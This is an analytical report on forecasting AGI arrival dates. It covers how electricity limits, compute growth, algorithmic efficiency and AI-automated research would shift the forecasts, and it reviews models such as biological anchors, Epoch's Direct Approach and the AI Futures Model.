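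At the other extreme, a shortage might not slow algorithmic progress at all. Tadepalli, drawing on work by Whitfill and colleagues, attributes 46 percent of the growth in time horizons to algorithms. If algorithmic progress continued at full speed, halving the growth of computing would slow the horizon's growth by only 27 percent. In the electricity example, reaching the one-month horizon would then take 18 months instead of 25.

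How far researchers can make up for missing computing depends on what experiments they need to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, computing and labour were strong substitutes, so more researchers could make up for missing chips. In the alternative, which assumes that experiments grow along with the leading AI models, the two were strong complements, so extra researchers achieved little without more computing. Both results are uncertain because Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research computing and wages.

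The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is evidence against a rule based on computing alone. According to The Indian Express, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing for experiments. Using a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45, Tadepalli reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to under half. The relevant data are not public, so this estimate relies on Anthropic's incentives. Both analyses still give labour, including AI labour, a substantial role, so Whitfill and colleagues probably overstate how much a power shortage slows algorithmic progress.

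But AI labour also needs electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four possible bottlenecks besides data: human labour, computing for experiments, computing for training, and computing for running AI systems. A power shortage tightens the three computing bottlenecks.

A developer could also reduce the effect of the shortage by moving computing from experiments to training. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one appendix that training takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing. With λ/β at 0.95, a one percent increase in training compute has nearly the same effect on the horizon as a one percent increase in experiment compute, but it takes far fewer chips. In the electricity example, taking enough computing from experiments to keep training compute growing at its old rate of 2.56 times a year would offset a little over 40 percent of the slowdown in the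 first year. The gain would shrink as experiments' share of computing fell. OpenAI could have made this change already, which suggests that experiments are worth more to it than the model implies.

### The faster trend since 2023

The rule fits the long-run trend well. With γ at 0.45 and λ/β at 0.95, the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as computing on a logarithmic scale. If computing quadruples every year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate, the horizon should double every 6.8 months, close to METR's figure of seven months.

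The rule does not fit the trend since 2023, in which the time horizon has doubled about every four months. By the rule's formula, computing would have had to grow more than tenfold a year to produce that trend. So steady growth in the time horizon, one of the two regularities behind the rule, has broken down since Whitfill and colleagues' data ended, or had begun to break down before then. The easy stretch that Fithian found on METR's scale can explain only part of the faster growth.

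The post *METR Time Horizons* contrasts the faster trend with Whitfill and colleagues' result and suggests that capability depends less on computing than people thought. Reinforcement learning raised capability while using only a fraction of companies' training compute. The post estimates that if horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than under the old trend, without computing costs growing any faster.

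The effect of a power shortage depends on where the extra speed comes from and whether it lasts. The table shows the effect in three cases when power growth falls from 2x to 1.3x a year, again for the step from 16 hours to one month.

| Source of the extra speed | Without a shortage | With a shortage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, and it lasts | 13.5 months | 25 months | 11.5 months |
| Something else, and it lasts | 13.5 months | 18 months | 5 months |
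| A temporary boost that has just ended | 24 months | 44 months | 20 months |

In the second case, growth in computing accounts for a doubling every seven months, and this part slows when computing growth slows, while the rest continues unchanged. One would expect this if AI systems are speeding up research and have enough chips to run on. In the third case, the horizon returns to the seven-month trend, as the post expected, before the shortage begins. The worked example uses the first case. Its delay of about a year is a reasonable middle estimate for this milestone, but the evidence would also support a delay of about six months or nearly two years.

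### OpenAI's larger plans of 2026

The constrained path has changed since 2025. Whitfill and colleagues expected computing growth to slow partly because of the lead times that Edelman and Ho describe in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, but they took the figures in their forecast from OpenAI's budget. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. By July the projection was $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month put it at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

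Going from 600 to 856 billion is a 43 percent increase. If OpenAI spread the increase evenly over the years and spent it in the same proportions, its research computing would be 43 percent higher at every date. Milestones would come earlier by the time computing takes to grow that much, which is about three months if it grows fourfold a year and eight months if it grows 1.66-fold. If most of the extra money came in 2029 and 2030, it would postpone the slowdown, which would bring distant milestones forward more than near ones.

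The real increase may be smaller because, as Stan points out, the February figure covered computing, while the July one covered computing and infrastructure. OpenAI also has to find the money. The July presentation projected revenue rising from roughly 36 billion dollars in 2026 to 350 billion in 2030, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that the company will use up another 40 billion dollars in 2027.

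Signed contracts suggest a lower total. The research firm Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements and got 614 billion dollars by 2030, according to a Chinese report (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). This assumes every project is on schedule, so data centre delays would reduce it. Bernstein expects annual spending under these contracts to peak at 184 billion dollars in 2031, though OpenAI could still sign more.

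A larger budget makes milestones arrive sooner only if OpenAI can power the chips it buys. In Whitfill and colleagues' original scenario, a shortage of money slowed computing growth before power or chips did. If OpenAI can finance its new plans, its computing will stay on the old trend for longer, until the supply of power or chips limits it.

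## Efficiency gains and AI-run research under a power limit

A developer whose power supply stops growing can still build more capable systems, because better chips and algorithms get more out of the same electricity. At constant power, better chips alone increase a developer's computing capacity by about 28% a year. Better algorithms probably contribute more, but the size of their contribution is much less certain. Researchers disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving as fast without more computing capacity for experiments.

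### What the estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure

The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Tadepalli cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, or a gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time was 4.5 to 14.3 months.

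Estimates based on what finished models can do tend to be higher. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, cite an efficiency gain of about 6 times a year, estimated with a method that puts many benchmarks on one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for all stages of training combined.

Other estimates concern the resources needed to run a model. According to Tadepalli, the compute needed to reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 3.2 a year (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8), after subtracting hardware gains. Prices for a given score have fallen faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in the studies that Genewein and colleagues cite, partly because of price competition and better hardware. These figures show how quickly the resources needed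 for an existing capability fall. They are weaker evidence about the resources needed to reach a new one, because developers who reproduce an existing capability know that it can be done and can train small models on the output of large ones.

The lowest estimate comes from a study that retrained older model designs with and without individual innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The remaining factor of 2.6, or about 1.1 per year, applies at any size.

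The table shows how much of a halt in power growth each estimate would offset. It assumes that power would otherwise have doubled every year and that algorithms keep improving at the same pace. The last column gives the delay for a threshold that the baseline would reach in three years.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute, power doubling | Growth in effective compute, power constant | Delay |
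|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (gains at any scale) | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 6.2 years |
| 3 times (pretraining) | 7.7 times | 3.8 times | 1.5 years |
| 6 times (many benchmarks) | 15 times | 7.7 times | 1 year |
| 10 times (all stages, high estimate) | 26 times | 13 times | 0.8 years |

Using the tenfold estimate instead of the threefold one shortens the delay by only about nine months. But if efficiency gains slowed in proportion to computing, as in Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the delay would be 8.4 years in every row. The date therefore depends more on what drives algorithmic progress than on its past speed.

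### Whether better algorithms need more computing

A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so experiments might have to grow along with the leading models. But good researchers, human or AI, can choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

The two opposite results in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* come from the same 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can make up for a shortage of computing, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits research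 no matter how much labour is available.

The baseline model gave an elasticity of 2.6. The alternative model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its leading model, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. It gave an elasticity of −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

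The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, with a third as much for research as for training, and applied it to every company and year. The number of near-frontier experiments, the main input of the alternative model, is therefore constant by assumption. The figure may also be wrong, since another estimate puts final training runs at only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year. This error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but a changing ratio could distort the results of both models.

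Even the alternative model only weakly supports the idea that a power shortage slows algorithmic progress. If training runs and research computing both grow more slowly, their ratio stays the same, and the company can run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The model gives stronger support to the claim that AI labour could not speed up research than to the claim that a shortage would slow research below its present pace.

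A stronger argument for dependence on computing is that many algorithmic gains appear only in large training runs. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) · T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise C only while A is below T. If T stops growing, C levels off at T², however good the algorithms become.

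The appendix also offers a less pessimistic explanation. Researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because they expected computing to grow. A shortage would give them a reason to look for other methods, and there is some evidence that they would find them. Between 2019 and 2026, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small early language model, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 a year. Some of the methods behind this speedup may have come from work on larger models, but gains this large are hard to reconcile with the estimate of 1.1.

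A middle assumption seems most reasonable, such as the one in Tadepalli's separate analysis of Anthropic, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45. By that formula, if staff grows 2.3-fold a year, halting the growth of power would reduce a threefold yearly efficiency gain to about twofold. The threshold three years away on the baseline would then come 3.4 years later than it does there.

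### Whether AI research can sustain itself

AI systems that do research add labour without hiring. An acceleration is self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing. If power stops growing, computing is nearly fixed, so only a self-sustaining acceleration could be expected to offset the limit for long. Weaker feedback would shorten the delay caused by the limit but not remove it.

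In September 2026, Cunningham and eight co-authors wrote the condition as a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort, which combines people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that both grow threefold a year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. Raising efficiency by one percent raises the index by about 0.065 points, so the third term is 6.5. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional ECI point must increase research effort by at least 15 percent.

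The observed figure is lower, at about 9 percent per point, compounded. It comes from spreading a fourfold productivity gain, recently reported by Anthropic's engineers, over the 16 points by which Claude Opus 4.8 outscores Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. The engineers probably overestimated their gain. Cunningham and his co-authors conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

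This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic efficiency growth. If efficiency has grown sixfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research rises to 1.6 and the required gain falls to just over 9 percent per point, almost exactly the observed figure. At tenfold growth, the required gain falls to 7 percent and the condition holds. The observed figure is also an average over 16 points, so it does not show recent changes. If the entire fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the gain over those points would be 19 percent per point.

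Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return to it is lower than Cunningham and his co-authors assume. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call their calibration "very loose". They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

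Tadepalli reaches a similarly uncertain result by separating two kinds of progress. AI systems can learn to do more AI research tasks, or do the same tasks with less computing. With a fixed number of chips, learning new tasks only divides those chips among more tasks. Efficiency gains provide more AI labour, but they eventually achieve little if people still have to do some essential tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both kinds of progress, and each must more than double whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

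Tadepalli measures progress in the tasks that AI can do by how much it raises the limit that human work places on research. The ratio of doublings for this progress is 3.45, well above 1, but for efficiency it is only 1.07. Both ratios exceed 1 in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that allow for uncertainty in the inputs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

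These simulations cannot show that AI labour would overcome a power limit, because the model leaves out computing for experiments. The model also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as only more efficient, although such judgement is prominent in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Good judgement would be especially valuable in a shortage because it would reduce the number of wasted experiments. In one of Anthropic's own comparisons, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64 percent of cases, up from 50 percent for the models the company released in 2025.

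Tests of AI working independently are less encouraging. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model, and that agents have so far contributed little to this task. The models started from a version that people had already made many times faster, so few easy improvements were left.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not bring AGI much closer. Cunningham and his co-authors think this acceleration is more likely in the near term for tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than for AI's abilities in general. A developer's algorithms could then improve rapidly while its systems remained too weak at other work to count as AGI.

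### When software gets ahead of the available computing

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models what happens if AI research produces the software for AGI before there is enough computing power to run it. Its capability scale runs from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of current methods, with AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. In the model, research without AI's help would reach AGI in 24 years, a figure Burtsev chose to roughly match expert surveys.

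The strength of the feedback from AI to research depends on the ratio

R = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much a gain in capability raises research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that effect that survives testing and development, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to a larger one when R is above 1, but its effect fades when R is below 1. In the scenario Burtsev uses to study physical limits, R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1, and falls back to about 0.75 by the time of AGI. Software reaches AGI after 12.9 years and superintelligence 11.8 years later.

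The physical limit enters through a second ratio:

F = available compute / compute AGI requires

Both quantities refer to the date when the unconstrained software path reaches AGI. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows by a factor of 1.28 a year, the rate that better chips alone provide at constant power. The delays in the table follow from these assumptions.

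| Ratio F | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | no delay | no delay |
| 2 | no delay | about 4 years |
| 0.75 | about 14 months | about 8 years |

If the available compute is 8 times what AGI requires, the supply exceeds the software's requirement throughout. At a ratio of 2, there is enough compute for AGI, but the requirement then grows faster than the supply. At 0.75, a quarter of the compute for AGI is missing. Adding it takes 14 months if compute grows 1.28-fold a year, and less than four months if it grows 2.56-fold.

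Burtsev states that these inputs are illustrative, not estimates of what AGI requires. Epoch AI's 2024 calculation gives a rough idea of how close to 1 the ratio of available to required power could be. In its central case, 8 gigawatts are available for a training run that needs 6, a ratio of 1.3. A developer with a smaller share of the country's computing might get 5 gigawatts, a ratio of 0.8. But the 6 gigawatts is what a run would need in 2030 if training compute follows its trend, and AGI could need much more or much less.

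Faster software progress makes the power limit more important. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, software reaches AGI after 4.5 years instead of 12.9, so computing has 8.4 fewer years to grow. A ratio of 8 would shrink to about 1, unless the better algorithms also reduced the compute AGI needs.

The model probably understates the delay from a severe power shortage. In these scenarios, the limit stops developers from running the new systems but does not weaken the feedback from AI to research. Burtsev notes that more computing can strengthen this feedback and shorten development cycles. If a power shortage slowed experiments, the software for AGI would also arrive later.

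### When efficiency raises the demand for electricity

Efficiency gains reduce the electricity each task needs, but they also make AI cheaper, so people use more of it, which economists call a rebound. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect cheaper AI to increase use most where people compete, as in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders would both run more of it.

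Whether an efficiency gain raises total electricity use depends on how strongly users respond to the lower price of computing. Suppose efficiency doubles and the price halves. If demand has a constant price elasticity of 0.7, meaning that computing use rises by about 0.7 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, electricity use falls by 19 percent. If the elasticity is 1.2, electricity use rises by 15 percent. At an elasticity of exactly 1, it stays the same.

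Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added AI computing to a model of the American energy system. If energy use per operation stays constant, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly 10 percent of the country's electricity. Changing the response of demand to price from 0.7 to 0.2 or 1.2 changes this electricity use by no more than 5 percent. But if a one percent rise in income increases demand for AI computing by 3.5 percent instead of 2.5, mid-century electricity use is about 150 percent higher.

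In this study, rapid efficiency gains in chips and data centres until 2035 reduce electricity demand so much that Kim and colleagues call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test. Slower gains also reduce demand, though rising incomes can more than offset the reduction.

However, the study is weak evidence against a large rebound. Its tests of the price response held efficiency constant, so they do not show how users would respond if efficiency gains made computing much cheaper. The scenarios with rising efficiency used a price response of 0.7, which is below the dividing line and so favours a fall in electricity use. Demand for computing also grows very slowly in the baseline, doubling between 2030 and 2050, whereas sales of new AI chip capacity have recently grown 2.5-fold in a single year.

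A rebound in demand can affect how developers divide their power between customers and research, but it cannot raise electricity use above a fixed limit. If a more efficient model needs half as much power to serve its customers, the developer can use the other half for training and experiments. If the lower price attracts twice as many requests, serving them would take as much power as before, and the developer would have to turn customers away to speed up its research.

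## From growth paths to a range of dates

One threshold and one growth path give one date. To get a range of dates, a modeller repeats the calculation many times with different inputs:

1. Draw the amount of effective compute that AGI requires from a probability distribution.
2. Draw a growth path for effective compute.
3. Record the year in which the path crosses the requirement.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the years.

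The year by which 10 percent of the draws have crossed is the 10th percentile, and the year by which half have crossed is the median. Draws that never cross still count toward the total, because leaving them out would make every percentile too early.

Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so the distribution for the threshold usually spans many orders of magnitude. The growth path is also uncertain, because power, chips, spending and algorithms could all grow faster or slower than expected. The simulation covers both uncertainties, but it can't cover the possibility that the model is wrong. If AGI depends on a discovery that more compute wouldn't speed up, every draw contains the same mistake, so running more of them won't reveal it.

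Modellers have to deal with that possibility outside the simulation, by combining several models or widening the resulting range by hand. Past accuracy gives them little guidance. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks both resolved forecasts to check its methods against and independent validation of its most influential models.

### A worked example from the start of 2027

Suppose AGI requires 10ˣ times the effective compute of early 2027, where x follows a bell curve with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The central estimate is then 10,000 times today's level. In the baseline, physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Effective compute therefore grows fifteenfold, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, each year. With a fixed path, the crossing date follows directly from x:

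baseline date = 2027 + x / 1.18

The constrained path is the same until the start of 2030, when effective compute has grown by 3.53 orders of magnitude. After that, a power shortage reduces growth to a doubling of compute and a doubling of efficiency each year, which together make 0.60 orders of magnitude. For any x above 3.53,

constrained date = 2030 + (x − 3.53) / 0.60

| Percentile | Requirement, as a multiple of today's level | Baseline | Constrained |
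|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 27 | 2028.2 | 2028.2 |
| 50th | 10,000 | 2030.4 | 2030.8 |
| 90th | 3.7 million | 2032.6 | 2035.0 |

The shortage does not change the 10th percentile, but it delays the median by less than five months and the 90th percentile by almost two and a half years. In 41 percent of the draws, AGI arrives before the shortage begins. In the others, the delay grows with the amount of progress still needed in 2030, because each year of baseline progress then takes almost two years. Comparing only the medians would therefore understate how much the shortage can delay AGI.

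If the shortage began at the start of 2028 instead, the 10th percentile would still move by only about two months, but the median would be 2032.7 and the 90th percentile 2036.9.

In about 2 percent of the draws, the requirement is below today's level. Since AGI has not arrived, a careful modeller would discard these draws. Doing so moves the baseline's 10th percentile from 2028.2 to 2028.4 and hardly changes the rest of the range.

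All of the spread in the baseline column comes from the threshold. Bengio and colleagues could not rule out efficiency growth anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year. If the requirement is fixed at 10,000 times today's level, varying the growth path across that range moves the date from 2031.0 to 2029.7. That is about 16 months, compared with more than four years from varying the threshold. In this example, better measurements of algorithmic progress would narrow the forecast much less than a better idea of what AGI requires.

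### Combining the two scenarios

A modeller who can't tell whether power will run short can give each scenario a weight and mix the two distributions. If w is the probability of a shortage,

P(AGI by year t) = w · P_constrained(t) + (1 − w) · P_baseline(t)

At equal weights, the 90th percentile of the mixture is 2033.8. By then, 98 percent of the baseline draws and 82 percent of the constrained draws have crossed, which averages to 90 percent. If the chance of a shortage is only one in four, the 90th percentile is 2033.1.

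Averaging the dates from two scenarios is different from mixing their probability distributions. Suppose someone is certain that AGI will arrive in 2030 if power is plentiful and in 2040 if it is not, and considers both cases equally likely. The average date is 2035, a year in which this person is sure AGI will not arrive. Mixing the distributions puts half the probability on 2030 and half on 2040.

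In the worked example, the average of the two 90th percentiles also happens to be 2033.8, but at the 99th percentile averaging gives 2036.4 and mixing gives 2037.6. The difference is larger if the shortage is more severe. If effective compute grew only 1.5-fold a year after 2030, the constrained 90th percentile would be 2047.2. Averaging that with the baseline's 90th percentile gives 2039.9, while mixing gives 2042.2. Averaging also gives a later median than mixing, 2031.5 rather than 2030.7, so it understates the uncertainty about the arrival date.

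### Arrival by about 2030 or much later

Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, have argued that AGI will probably arrive either by about 2030 or much later. Spending, computing and the number of researchers are all growing far faster than they can for long. While they do, AI passes quickly through many levels of effective compute, any of which might turn out to be enough for AGI. Once growth slows, it takes much longer to try each new level, so the chance of arrival in any one year falls:

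chance of arrival per year ≈ chance per order of magnitude × orders of magnitude per year

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the next ten orders of magnitude of effective compute. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, the chance of arrival is about 12 percent in each year from 2027. If compute and efficiency each grew by only 50 percent a year from 2030, effective compute would grow by 0.35 orders of magnitude a year, and the annual chance would drop to 3.5 percent. AGI would then have a 35 percent chance of arriving in the three years before 2030, and the other 65 percent would be spread over the next 18 years.

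The "much later" part depends on a sharp slowdown and a very uncertain threshold. In the worked example, growth roughly halves in 2030. The share of draws that cross the threshold each year falls from 20 percent in 2029 to 12 percent in 2030, and is still 9 percent in 2033. Nine out of ten draws have crossed by 2035, so this version of the argument supports "by 2030 or a few years later".

AI systems that take over research could also keep progress going after the other inputs slow down, but the argument already allows for this. If AI begins to drive its own development before money and electricity run short, AGI comes early. Otherwise, the slowdown also makes it harder for that feedback to start.

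The date of the slowdown is less certain. If OpenAI's expanded spending plans succeed, fast growth lasts longer, and the period with the highest yearly chance of AGI arriving extends into the 2030s.

### Biological anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is the best-known early model of this kind. TAI stands for transformative AI, AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI by comparison with biology. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 10²⁴ in thirty years, which suggests a low estimate. All the computing done by nervous systems during evolution, roughly 10⁴¹ operations, suggests a very high one. She gave most weight to estimates in between, for training a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain.

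Her growth path capped spending on the largest training run at 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy, and it assumed that improvements in hardware and algorithms would eventually level off. Her median date was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough, a lower threshold than before.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the amount of computing the brain does is a poor guide to what a machine of a different design would need, just as a bird's energy use is a poor guide to an aeroplane's. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation that employed Cotra, replied that the model is useful for setting rough bounds on the date rather than pinpointing it, which supports the width of her range more than its median.

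### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI tried to avoid biology in its Direct Approach of 2023, which estimates the requirement from measurements of language models. It starts from a scaling law, a formula for a model's error in predicting text (its loss, L):

L = E + A·N^−α + B·D^−β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training data, and E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because human text is partly unpredictable. The smaller the gap between L and E, the more closely the model's writing resembles human writing, and the more text a judge has to read to tell the two apart. Epoch counts AI as transformative when a human judge would need to read about as much text as a scientific paper contains to tell the difference. Its 80 percent interval for that length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

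People are worse than an ideal statistical judge at telling a model's text from human text. Epoch's central guess is that they need 53 times as much text, so the model can make larger errors before a person notices.

The requirement depends heavily on these lengths. With Epoch's central exponents (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28) and the best balance of data and parameters, halving the gap takes about 90 times as much computing. Doubling the length of text a judge needs therefore raises the requirement about 90-fold, and going from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens raises it by 13 orders of magnitude.

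Epoch then shifts the distribution towards lower values. It regards the result as an upper limit, because developers may find a more efficient route to good reasoning than imitating human text. Every requirement moves two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰. Epoch also adjusts the distribution because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI.

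The growth path combines spending, computing per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Spending starts at $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and grows until it approaches a limit of between 0.0137 and 1.46 percent of gross world product. In 2023 that range was roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. A smooth function keeps the trend v below the limit l:

κ(v, l) = l · (1 − e^(−v/l))

When the trend v is far below the limit l, κ is almost equal to v. When v reaches l, κ is 63 percent of l, and it never exceeds l. Epoch applies the same function to algorithmic efficiency. Epoch's model has no energy constraint, but a modeller could add one by setting l to the largest run that the available electricity would support.

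The simulation gave a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. The chance of transformative AI was 57 percent by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050, but only 91 percent by 2100. The limits on growth help produce this long tail, a pattern Todd and Aschenbrenner also describe. Until January 2024, Epoch rescaled the results as if transformative AI were certain to arrive this century, which obscured the draws that never crossed the threshold.

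The dates in the earliest tenth of the distribution have now passed without transformative AI, which alone is no evidence against the model. A little over half of the remaining draws cross the threshold by 2030.

A stronger criticism is that the threshold relies on opinion, because both the required length of text and the 53-fold factor come from polls of Epoch's staff. Epoch calls the factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model, since nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot machine-written text. The scaling law also comes from internet text rather than scientific writing. Epoch replies that the model illustrates what extrapolation implies, not Epoch's overall view. It also warns that such models can overstate the chance of very late dates because they leave out the economic processes behind the trends. The median of 2029 is therefore weaker evidence than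 the elaborate calculation suggests.

### The AI Futures Model in 2026

The AI Futures Model uses a nearer milestone, the automated coder, and its makers revise it every few months. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80 percent time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At a constant doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months, so it could explain around a third of his revision.

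The model allows the growth rates of its inputs to change over time. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and progress to slow as a result, leaving aside AI's contribution to research. According to the AI Futures Project, this slowdown also extends the late end of the forecast, because the same uncertainty about capability covers more years when progress is slower.

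The threshold is hard to set using time horizons because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two other ways to set it. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They extrapolate this trend to the revenue they would expect once an automated coder exists. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies.

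In the simplest version of the uplift method, (uplift − 1) grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. (Uplift − 1) therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and reaches that level in about May 2028.

The starting value is hard to measure. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would bring the arrival of the automated coder forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thinks those numbers are too low because developers who find AI useful were less willing to take part. A starting value of 1.2 would put the arrival in spring 2029.

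Each author combines the three methods in a weighted mixture. The methods give similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. The methods also share one projection of computing growth, so their agreement is not evidence that the projection is right. If a power shortage slowed that growth, all three dates would be too early.

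The forecasters then adjust the model's results for what it may have missed. Brendan Halstead's results gave a 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He considered this overconfident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but he chose 2030 for the same reason and now thinks 2030 was the better estimate. Since August, all the forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so they exclude delays such as government intervention.

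### The revision of November 2026

Less than three months later, the group changed its forecast much more, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's August forecast, the group's most aggressive, the chance of that had been less than 4 percent.

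All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is more demanding than April's automated coder, so comparing the two dates directly would understate the revision. Lifland's median for the same milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

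One method uses the old model but keeps only the simulated paths that match the new estimate. Among the paths in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027. Requiring the paths to also match an earlier estimate, a 1.2-fold speedup in May, gives later dates because it selects paths with slower growth. Simpler extrapolations that do not use the full model give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

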